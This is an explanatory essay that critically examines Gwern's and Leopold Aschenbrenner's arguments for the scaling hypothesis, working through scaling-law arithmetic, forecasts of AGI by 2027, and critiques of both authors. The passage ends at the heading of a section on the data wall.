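# Gwern, Aschenbrenner and the independent case for the scaling hypothesis

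## What is the scaling hypothesis, and who argued for it outside the AI companies?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks, trained by simple methods, become generally intelligent once they are large enough and have enough computation and data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. In 2020, most AI researchers instead believed that general intelligence would need complicated designs and new algorithms, not just more computing power.

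Two essays popularized the hypothesis outside the AI companies' own publications. Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Both essays build on measurements that OpenAI researchers published in 2020.

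### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, it does this repeatedly on existing text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually came next would have received higher probabilities. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

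Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large general collection before any further training for particular tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes a collection made up mostly of web pages, plus two sets of books and the English Wikipedia. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens. It saw the Wikipedia text about 3.4 times but less than half of the largest set of web pages, because the researchers sampled what they judged to be better text more often.

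Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For GPT-3, that comes to 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Papers of the time reported compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

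Quantities like these are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, so it is about two orders of magnitude larger.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Researchers average this over text they kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising. A loss of zero would mean the model had given every correct token a probability of 1. The unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Gwern often uses bits per character instead, so his figures need converting before they can be compared with a loss in nats per token.

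### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss each time. Plotted on axes marked in powers of ten, loss fell along nearly straight lines as model size, data or compute grew, provided that neither of the other two was limiting performance. The network's internal arrangement mattered surprisingly little. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This is relevant to the scaling hypothesis because it suggests that, at least within one family of designs, size matters far more than the details of construction.

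A straight line on such axes is a power law, a formula in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. With GPT-3 and its smaller siblings, Brown and colleagues extended the line for compute by two more orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from it. Their fitted formula is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss in nats per token and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. Putting in GPT-3's 3,640 gives a loss of about 1.73.

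Suppose someone trains a model with ten times as much compute. Ten to the power −0.048 is about 0.895, so the loss falls by a little over a tenth, from 1.73 to 1.55. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by this same factor. The drop from 1.73 to 1.55 means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) on the correct next token rises from about 18% to about 21%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. The line on the chart is straight, but each equal step along it takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

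The formula is fitted to observations and has no accepted derivation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes why loss follows a power law as unclear. Kaplan and colleagues also said that the line must level off somewhere, because human text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. They found a contradiction in their own results too. Under the training recipe they recommended, the amount of data grows slowly as compute grows, and eventually there would be too little data to reach the loss that the compute formula predicts. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way on the numbers. GPT-3 was already close to that region when Brown and colleagues reported that the trend was holding.

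The formula predicts only a model's loss. It has no term for arithmetic, translation or planning, and does not specify the loss at which any of these abilities appears. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would translate into better performance on language tasks, and warned that a smooth curve may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. Gwern works out what the formula gives for a much larger successor to GPT-3, but says he does not know what such a model would be able to do and knows of nobody who does.

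### Three claims that often run together

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making models larger will, if continued far enough, lead to general intelligence. Discussions of scaling often confuse it with two other claims, that loss keeps falling as models grow and that abilities keep improving as loss falls.

The claim about loss had the best support in 2020 because it rested on measurements over many orders of magnitude. Its weakness, as with any fitted curve, is that it may not hold beyond the measured range.

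The evidence for the claim about abilities is looser. Brown and colleagues tested models of eight sizes on dozens of tasks and found that, for most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. One task was LAMBADA, which requires a model to supply the last word of a passage. Other researchers had found that doubling model size improved results on it by only 1.5%, and had concluded that adding hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then scored 76% without worked examples in its prompt and 86% with them, compared with an earlier best of 68%. The examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%, a reversal nobody could have predicted from the loss curve.

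Other results were much less impressive. On Natural Questions, a test of detailed factual knowledge, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt reached 29.9%, while a system with special training and access to a library of documents reached 44.5%. GPT-3 also did poorly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Abilities seem to have improved on average as loss fell, but at very different rates from task to task.

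The scaling hypothesis goes further than either of these claims, because it requires the improvement to extend to everything that general intelligence involves, at a level of compute and data that people can actually assemble. Someone can therefore accept every point on the loss curve, accept that better prediction brings better test scores, and still expect the process to stop short of general intelligence. Conversely, if loss fell more slowly than the formula gives, general intelligence might still arrive, but later or at greater cost. Evidence about the exponent −0.048 is thus relevant to the hypothesis but cannot settle it.

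Gwern distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. In the weak form, which he attributes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, general intelligence will need a number of distinct algorithms, somewhat like the parts of a brain, which researchers must invent one by one, although each can then be scaled up. People who mention the scaling hypothesis without qualification usually mean the strong form, which is the one Gwern defends.

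Aschenbrenner's position is similar, but he counts more than raw compute. He includes gains from better training methods and from what he calls "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His forecast therefore depends partly on continued invention, though mostly of a routine kind. He also names a specific year, whereas Gwern said in 2020 only that the pace would depend on investment and on how fast computing power grew.

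### The two authors

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American freelance writer and researcher who publishes on his own website, usually as Gwern. In *About Gwern*, he says he lives frugally on readers' donations and gains on some old Bitcoin. His list of past clients includes the magazine *Wired*, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, but no AI companies.

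Branwen was skeptical at first. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a 2024 conversation with the podcaster, he recalls reading the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and finding it ludicrous that enough computing power would somehow produce the right algorithm. His doubts weakened over the years as he watched networks grow and spread to new uses, and he came to treat GPT-3 as the crucial test. He says he wrote the essay out of anger at people on Twitter who read the GPT-3 results as proof that scaling worked badly.

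Gwern was independent in the sense that no laboratory paid him, employed him or could edit what he wrote. He had no evidence of his own about how loss falls with scale, because a private individual could not train a model of GPT-3's size. The scaling charts in his essay come from OpenAI's papers. But he could use the finished model, and he published a large collection of its writing, which he thought showed more than the standard benchmarks did. His financial interest in the conclusion looks small. He received donations totalling six figures in the years after the Patel interview, which presented him as the anonymous writer who had foreseen the course of AI, but he had taken his position long before.

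Aschenbrenner's independence from the AI companies is less clear. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that he entered Columbia University at fifteen, graduated first in his class in 2021 and went on to work at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. He says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He published his essay that June. Its opening page states that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip" (talk in San Francisco). He dedicates it to Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and thanks several researchers at AI laboratories for discussions that shaped his views.

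Aschenbrenner was not writing as a company spokesman, and readers can check most of his figures against public sources. But he had learned the subject inside OpenAI, and most of his circle was already convinced. He also drew on gossip, which is poor evidence for outsiders because they cannot tell which statements depend on it or who first passed it on.

Aschenbrenner also launched an investment fund alongside the essay, under the same name, Situational Awareness. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the essay became the hedge fund's investment thesis, by which time the fund had grown to $1.5 billion. Several of his former OpenAI colleagues, according to Fortune (2025), regard him as a lucky novice who repackaged hype as a pitch to investors, while his admirers say he saw what was coming more clearly than anyone else. Hedgeweek's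 *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported in November 2026 that the fund still managed more than $10 billion after heavy losses that summer, with an estimated $5 billion of it in the AI company Anthropic.

Aschenbrenner's fund profits if he is right about AI. It can also profit if he is wrong but enough investors believe him for a while, because it holds shares, and share prices follow expectations. That is a reason to check his arithmetic carefully and to give his confidence less weight than his numbers. It does not show that he is insincere, because a person who really expected AGI by 2027 might well invest accordingly.

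The two essays are not fully independent of each other either. Aschenbrenner links to Gwern's collection of GPT-3 writing to illustrate what impressed people about the model, and Gwern's page now refers readers to *Situational Awareness*. Both men also rely on trends that the companies' researchers were among the first to publish. Their agreement with OpenAI about scaling therefore adds two outside interpretations of largely shared evidence, but little new measurement.

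## Why did Gwern conclude from GPT-3 that larger networks would become generally intelligent?

Gwern had expected scaling to be near its limit by 2020. Earlier large language models, among them Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had given him the impression that the curves were starting to bend, and he thought that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going on. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and its loss was still close to the line. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he concluded that models with trillions of parameters were feasible and worth building. GPT-3 had cost roughly $5 million to train, and he put the budget for its much larger successors at perhaps $10 million to $100 million. (Gwern still edits the page. Some passages carry later dates, and the undated ones may not all go back to May 2020.)

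GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt impressed Gwern more than its straight loss curve, which is evidence only about loss. If a researcher typed several ungrammatical sentences, each followed by a corrected version, and then one more ungrammatical sentence, GPT-3 would write the correction. Its parameters do not change while it does this. Brown and colleagues usually supplied between 10 and 100 examples, and nobody had designed the network to use them. Gwern calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and regards it as a difference in kind from GPT-2.

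Brown and colleagues use the same word more cautiously. They leave open whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognises one it met in training. They point out that the ability to translate must come from training, since a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to learn French from. Other cases look more like learning on the spot. When GPT-3 was given the definition of an invented verb, "screeg", it used the verb in a plausible sentence and made up the past tense "screeghed". Gwern's reading therefore goes further than the paper's evidence, at least for some of the tasks.

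### The blessings of scale

Gwern calls the wider pattern the "blessings of scale". As the network, the data and the range of problems grow together, training becomes more stable and the network handles new cases better. One of his examples comes from CoinRun and Procgen, video games that generate their own levels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels learn those levels one by one and get worse at others, but agents trained on thousands begin to succeed on levels they have not seen in training.

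Gwern's proposed explanation is that a large network contains a vast number of sub-models, which compete to predict the data. Those that memorise or rely on superficial cues learn fastest, so they do best early in training. For example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would occupy, so memorising takes less space while the data contains few sums. But there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and a table of answers has to grow with every new example while the procedure stays the same size. With enough examples, the procedure becomes the simplest way to predict the data, and training settles on it, perhaps abruptly. Gwern extends this to meta-learning: if text contains countless slightly different tasks, a general method for picking up tasks eventually takes less space than a separate solution for each.

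He offers this as a suggestion, drawing on several disputed theories of why large networks generalise. It is a reasonable account of addition, which is common on the web. But he doesn't estimate how much data any other skill needs, and if people rarely use a skill in writing, there might never be enough examples to make the general solution more efficient.

### The pretraining thesis

Gwern argues that predicting text well requires abilities as general as reasoning, a claim he calls the pretraining thesis. To explain it, he traces how a model's loss falls from the level of random guessing. He measures the loss in bits per character and says the figures are only illustrative, based on his experience with small networks that predict one letter at a time.

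| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 possible bytes are equally likely |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start to mean something |
| 1–2 | Prose that sounds human for a few sentences |
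| about 0.7 | Gwern's figure for a human reader |

The early gains in prediction are large and need no understanding, but the later ones are tiny. Gwern imagines a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she", or "he", likes sweet things. If a model guesses the pronoun at random, its loss is one bit higher than that of a model that always gets it right. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, although any human reader would notice the mistake. Other mistakes, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after describing him as alive, add even less to the loss.

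So the errors that matter most to a reader hardly affect the average. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it still has to learn many rare cases that depend on causes, intentions or logic, and Gwern concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". He compares this with human lives, in which most people perform everyday actions equally well, but one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

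Gwern had known this argument for years without believing it. He calls it logically impeccable but too much like a magic trick, and likens it to AIXI, a mathematical recipe for a perfect agent that no real computer could run. The necessary training signal might require more text than exists. The networks might be too small by a hundred orders of magnitude, have the wrong design and stop improving, or spend all their capacity on absorbing more facts and never learn to reason. The argument described where perfect prediction would lead, but gave no evidence of how far away that was. GPT-3 changed his mind because it suggested that the useful part of the curve could be reached for a few million dollars.

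### The strong hypothesis and DeepMind's weak one

In Gwern's account, DeepMind held the weak version of the hypothesis. It also expected to need enormous amounts of compute, but mainly to find the right algorithms. Gwern guessed that DeepMind would need another decade or two to invent these algorithms one by one, with few surprises until it finally put them together. On the strong version, training itself will produce functions such as memory, exploration and planning wherever they help with the task.

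GPT-3's use of examples favours the strong version, since one such function appeared in a network trained only to predict text. Gwern also cited Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher, who said his team had seen meta-learning appear in its own systems whatever the architecture, and remarked, "You can't stop it." Still, the unplanned appearance of one function does not show that all the others will appear too. Gwern was also describing DeepMind as an outsider. He attributed the weak hypothesis chiefly to its head, Demis Hassabis, and was unsure whether its co-founder Shane Legg shared it.

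Gwern also thought that general intelligence would take more than text prediction. Asked whether GPT was part of AGI, he answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He pictured an agent built around a network 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, video and other data. The agent would also learn thousands of tasks, such as coding, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In a note added in October 2025, he judged that this is roughly what happened.

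### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Gwern writes that GPT-3 "halved" GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asks what a further drop of 30% would bring. But the first number is in bits per token and the second is in nats. He got the GPT-2 number by reading a perplexity of about 10 off a chart and taking its base-2 logarithm. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The 1.73 comes from the scaling formula for GPT-3, which uses nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25%.

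Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, and Brown and colleagues extend the same trend. The magnitudes agree too. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for compute gives (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.050, or about 1.76, at GPT-3's compute, and their formula for model size gives (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076, or about 2.30, for a network the size of GPT-2. Even the corrected comparison is rough, because GPT-2's figure is for WebText, its own collection of web pages, while Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3 on held-out text from a different mixture.

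Correcting the error doesn't weaken Gwern's argument. With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.24, which is 28% lower than GPT-3's. He thought this drop was smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but in consistent units the two are about the same size. If a drop of about a quarter was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, another drop of that size was worth taking seriously.

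### The 2.2-million-fold calculation

In a footnote, Gwern estimates how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as people do, and calls the extrapolation irresponsible. He had little evidence. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *better language models*, gives a human perplexity of about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but he could find no source for that figure. GPT-3 scored 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them. On another test, GPT-2 had scored 43, compared with a heavily extrapolated human figure of 12. From these figures, he guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's.

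Half of 1.73 is about 0.86. Setting the formula equal to that,

2.57 × C^(−0.048) = 0.86

gives a C of about 8 billion petaflop/s-days, or 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That is between 21 and 22 doublings. If the compute of the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, 22 doublings would take a little over six years, and Gwern arrives at 2027.

He then makes a second estimate, assuming that spending does not grow rapidly and that the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months. A model that would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020 would then cost $1 billion in 2038. The eleven-year gap between 2027 and 2038 depends on how fast budgets grow. Gwern remarked that most people expected the 3.4-month trend to break down soon, and no training run by the end of 2026 had come anywhere near 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Aschenbrenner also names 2027, but this is a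 coincidence, since his argument does not use Gwern's calculation.

The result also depends heavily on what "twice the error" means. Gwern's evidence was in perplexities, but he halved the loss. Halving GPT-3's perplexity instead gives a human loss of about 1.04 nats, which would take only about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute to reach.

A larger problem is that people are bad at this task. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports two experiments that compared people with models on ordinary web text. The people consistently did worse than even GPT-2-large, a smaller version of GPT-2, both in perplexity and in how often their first guess was right. Gwern's own figures also suggest that GPT-3 had passed humans. Its loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, and Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their data, which gives roughly 0.58 bits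 per character. Gwern's figure for humans is 0.7, though the texts differ and the comparison is loose. The gap that 2.2 million times the compute was supposed to close probably did not exist.

This weakens the pretraining thesis in one respect. Gwern asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string of text as well as a person. But 0.7 bits is an average, and a model can beat people on average because it knows more names and stock phrases, while still doing worse on the few sentences that require thought. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly suggests that models may owe their advantage to their greater store of knowledge and may still be poor at planning. Perfect prediction might well require understanding, but a model can reach human-level average loss without it, so reaching that level can't mark the thesis's success as it was supposed to.

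### Does lower loss bring better reasoning?

The blogger nostalgebraist accepted most of Gwern's argument but still expected little from larger models. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) breaks the argument into four steps. nost accepts the first three, which are that loss will keep falling as compute and data grow, that it may fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities. nost rejects the fourth, that models become more intelligent quickly enough, as loss falls, for this to matter at scales people can afford. The scaling curves are important if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes one order of magnitude of compute, but not if it takes a hundred orders of magnitude.

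The main evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed more intelligent than GPT-2, and nost doubted that the tests showed this. BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks for which Brown and colleagues reported results for both, once researchers had trained it specifically on those tasks. Larger models may also score better partly because they are better at inferring the intended task from the prompt. nost cites another writer, janus, who tested GPT-3 on French-to-English translation and found that without examples in the prompt, it often failed because it did not attempt a translation. The examples seemed to help mainly by making the request clear.

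After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost had the impression that larger models made the same senseless mistakes, only less often. In one GPT-3 plot summary, Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter stories, dies and later turns up alive in a hospital wing. nost predicted that larger models would be useful but "banal", and that their abstract reasoning would achieve little.

janus replied that rarer mistakes can make a great difference. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single bad one ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. On this view, even if nost was right about the samples, steady improvement could turn a useless system into a reliable one. nost answered that the effect is strong only while a model's accuracy is passing through the right range for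 the task. By the time the post appeared, in November 2021, nost no longer fully endorsed all of it, and had added preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Such jumps are what Gwern's account of competing sub-models would lead one to expect.

The forecast nost made about language models was wrong, because later models descended from them had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics by the end of 2026. It is harder to judge whether nost was right to object to relying on falling loss, because those later models were also trained with reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues had written in 2020 that scaling up pure prediction was likely to hit limits, and had suggested reinforcement learning as one remedy.

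nost's reply to janus also contains a diagnosis that has aged better than the forecast. It describes human reasoning as a "babbler" that produces ideas and a "critic" that throws most of them out. GPT-3 had only the first, since it could not take back a bad sentence once it had written it. Later models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, can notice a mistake and start again before they answer. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* also cites work from 2023 which argues that some tasks of several steps, otherwise impossible to learn by prediction, become learnable when the training text spells out each step. The later models bear out Gwern's broader picture of a large pretrained network with reinforcement learning on top. They do not show that lower loss would have produced the reasoning by itself, and nost had allowed that language models might one day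 be components of an AGI.

### Would anyone follow OpenAI?

Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race. Google Brain and DeepMind had the staff, hardware and money, but in his view they lacked the conviction. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that nobody else had trained a comparable model larger than the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG.

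Gwern's view of the other labs held for some months but was wrong within two years. His May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reports that several organisations had built equivalents of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scaling. He still considered scaling a minority view among researchers, many of whom were hostile to it. "The curves have not bent", he wrote, but he had changed his mind about what to scale. In 2020 he had looked forward to trillions of parameters, but he now expected parameter counts to stop growing, because DeepMind's Chinchilla study had shown that the existing large models had trained on too little data for their size.

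Gwern made a similar mistake in the follow-up, where he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its popularity pushed rivals to release their own models. Google merged its two laboratories and had them build a competitor, Gemini. In a later note, Gwern calls his prediction "the most important wrong prediction" on his list. Both mistakes concern how companies would behave, and neither counts against his view of neural networks. They affect his timing, though, because he had made the pace of progress depend on investment, and the race he thought unlikely brought in far more money.

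## How did Aschenbrenner get from GPT-4 to AGI by 2027?

Gwern's only date for human-level prediction came from a footnote he did not trust, but Aschenbrenner, writing four years later, made the date his main claim. The first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, adds up what went into the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, estimates what AI companies will add by the end of 2027, and concludes that the next improvement will be about as large. Aschenbrenner puts GPT-2 at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-schooler. He thinks another improvement of that size would probably produce a model that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by AGI.

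### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counts growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a lab uses 100 times as much compute as before, and better methods let it reach a given performance with a tenth of the compute, its effective compute grows 1,000-fold. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the two gains add, giving 2 + 1 = 3.

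| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Four years at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 | 4 |

The past compute figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It puts GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, GPT-4 used 2,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, although *Situational Awareness* gives the lower end as 3,000. For the future, Aschenbrenner considers 2 more orders of magnitude of compute very likely, on a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He considers 3 plausible, on a cluster costing more than $100 billion, and mentions a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning one.

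The long-run growth rate of compute, 0.5 OOM a year, also comes from Epoch AI's data, which cover about fifteen years of notable models. The growth came mainly from rising investment and chips specialised for AI. Moore's law, the steady improvement of ordinary computer chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even at its best.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the growth in algorithmic efficiency starts from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. For language models, he relies on Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that better methods double effective compute about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A doubling is 0.30 OOM, so the central estimate is 0.43 OOM a year, slightly below his 0.5. Over four years, this gives 1.7 OOMs,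 with an interval of 1.0 to 3.2, very close to his range of 1 to 3.

He also estimates that the cost of getting about half the problems right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years, though the product of his two cautious multipliers, 20 and 30, is 600. As he acknowledges, these are the costs of running models rather than training them, so they show that methods were improving quickly but are weak evidence for the rate of improvement his forecast needs.

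### Four orders of magnitude or five?

Aschenbrenner's headline figure is a 100,000-fold increase, or 5 OOMs. But his yearly rates for compute and efficiency add up to 1 OOM, which gives 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold, over four years. His best guess for efficiency is 2 OOMs, so the total reaches 5 only if compute grows by the 3 OOMs he calls plausible rather than the 2 he calls very likely. He illustrates the total by saying that a lab in 2027 could train a GPT-4-level model in a minute instead of three months. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this matches an increase of 5 OOMs, while 4 OOMs would cut the time to about 13 minutes.

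Counting from GPT-4's release date closes most of the gap. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027, and 1 OOM a year over that period comes to about 4.75 OOMs. However, Aschenbrenner doesn't make this argument, and he counts the period as four years.

The missing OOM matters because Aschenbrenner wants a jump as large as the last one. That jump was 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so the next must be in the upper half of his range of 3 to 6. A gain of 4 would be smaller than even the lowest estimate of the last jump. During that jump, training compute grew by almost 1 OOM a year, about twice the long-run rate, because OpenAI went from a small experiment with GPT-2 to a whole data centre with GPT-3. Aschenbrenner treats that step as exceptional. Extending his straight line at its long-run slope therefore gives a smaller jump than the one he wants to repeat.

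The efficiency row also has a problem, because effective compute treats a better method as multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small networks with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate reductions would have given 21.7. The largest innovation was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, on which all the GPT models are based. The Transformer's advantage grew as the networks got larger.

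When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of data and parameters made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured in OOMs. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so its successors cannot gain from that switch again. A trend that looks exponential when measured from an LSTM may be flat when measured from a Transformer. This is a good reason to doubt that the 2012–2023 rate of 0.5 OOM a year applies to the years after GPT-4. The evidence is not conclusive, because Gundlach and colleagues used networks with at most 29 million parameters and left improvements in training data out of the total as too uncertain.

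### Unhobbling

Most people would do badly at mathematics if they had to answer every problem with the first thing that came to mind. Language models answered this way until researchers began prompting them to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. Aschenbrenner calls such changes "unhobbling" because they let a model use an ability it already had. By his estimate, chain-of-thought helps on mathematics and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute would.

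His other examples include preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. Raters liked a small model with this training as much as one over 100 times larger without it. Another example is scaffolding, a program around the model that makes it plan, try several solutions and criticise them. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real software problems in the SWE-Bench test, and between 14% and 23% with the scaffolding of Devin, a programming agent.

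He also cites results from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, for several systems built on the same pretrained network. The systems attempted agent tasks such as repairing a server or building a simple website. In his summary, success rose from 5% with the GPT-4 base model to 20% with the version OpenAI first released, and then to nearly 40% with better training, tools and scaffolding.

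METR's own account is less encouraging about further gains. OpenAI's further training had raised the score from 5% to 30% by June 2023. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had a second model choose among eight actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such tasks, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It had spent only a day or two getting the base model to perform, so the initial 5% may be too low.

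How many OOMs is all this worth? Aschenbrenner admits that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as compute, and he leaves it out of the 3 to 6. (One of his charts nevertheless stacks it on top of the other two, with the caption "Rough illustration".) He takes a typical gain of 5 to 30 times from a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The survey proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, defined as

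C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the compute that an unimproved model would need to match the improved one's score.

The size of the gain depends on the test. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with preference training, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900x (over 3.5 OOMs) in following instructions, more than 130x (over 2 OOMs) on some other language tasks, and none on many others. Extra pretraining usually helps more broadly, so the two kinds of gain are not interchangeable even when they are the same size.

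Aschenbrenner cannot measure unhobbling. This is a serious weakness, because his forecast needs it to turn a very good chatbot into AGI in his sense, a "drop-in remote worker". Such a system would know its employer's documents and habits, use a computer as people do, and work alone on a project for weeks. He accepts that if unhobbling fails, the result may be only an expert chatbot.

### From minutes of thought to months

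Aschenbrenner tries to convert one kind of unhobbling, longer thinking, into training compute. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, or 240,000 tokens a week. He estimates that a chatbot in 2024 could make good use of only hundreds of tokens on a problem, equivalent to a few minutes of human thinking. Several million tokens would be equivalent to months. Going from hundreds to millions multiplies test-time compute, the computation spent on an answer, by about 10,000, or 4 OOMs.

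To convert this into training compute, he uses an experiment with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play it. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, and Jones varied how far it searched. A network with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. A factor of 15 is 1.18 OOMs, so

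4 / 1.18 ≈ 3.4

and 4 OOMs of test-time compute would be worth about 3.4 OOMs of training. Aschenbrenner rounds this down to 3, and compares it with the whole jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The conversion is doubtful even for Hex. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, a range of less than 3 OOMs, and found that a given network's strength levelled off as its search grew. Hex also has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can follow a line of play to the end and see whether it worked. A model that spends a month on a research project has few such checks. Aschenbrenner noted that the models of 2024 went wrong or got stuck when they wrote at length, and suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to correct themselves. He was right about the method, but its success does not confirm the conversion rate.

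### The data wall

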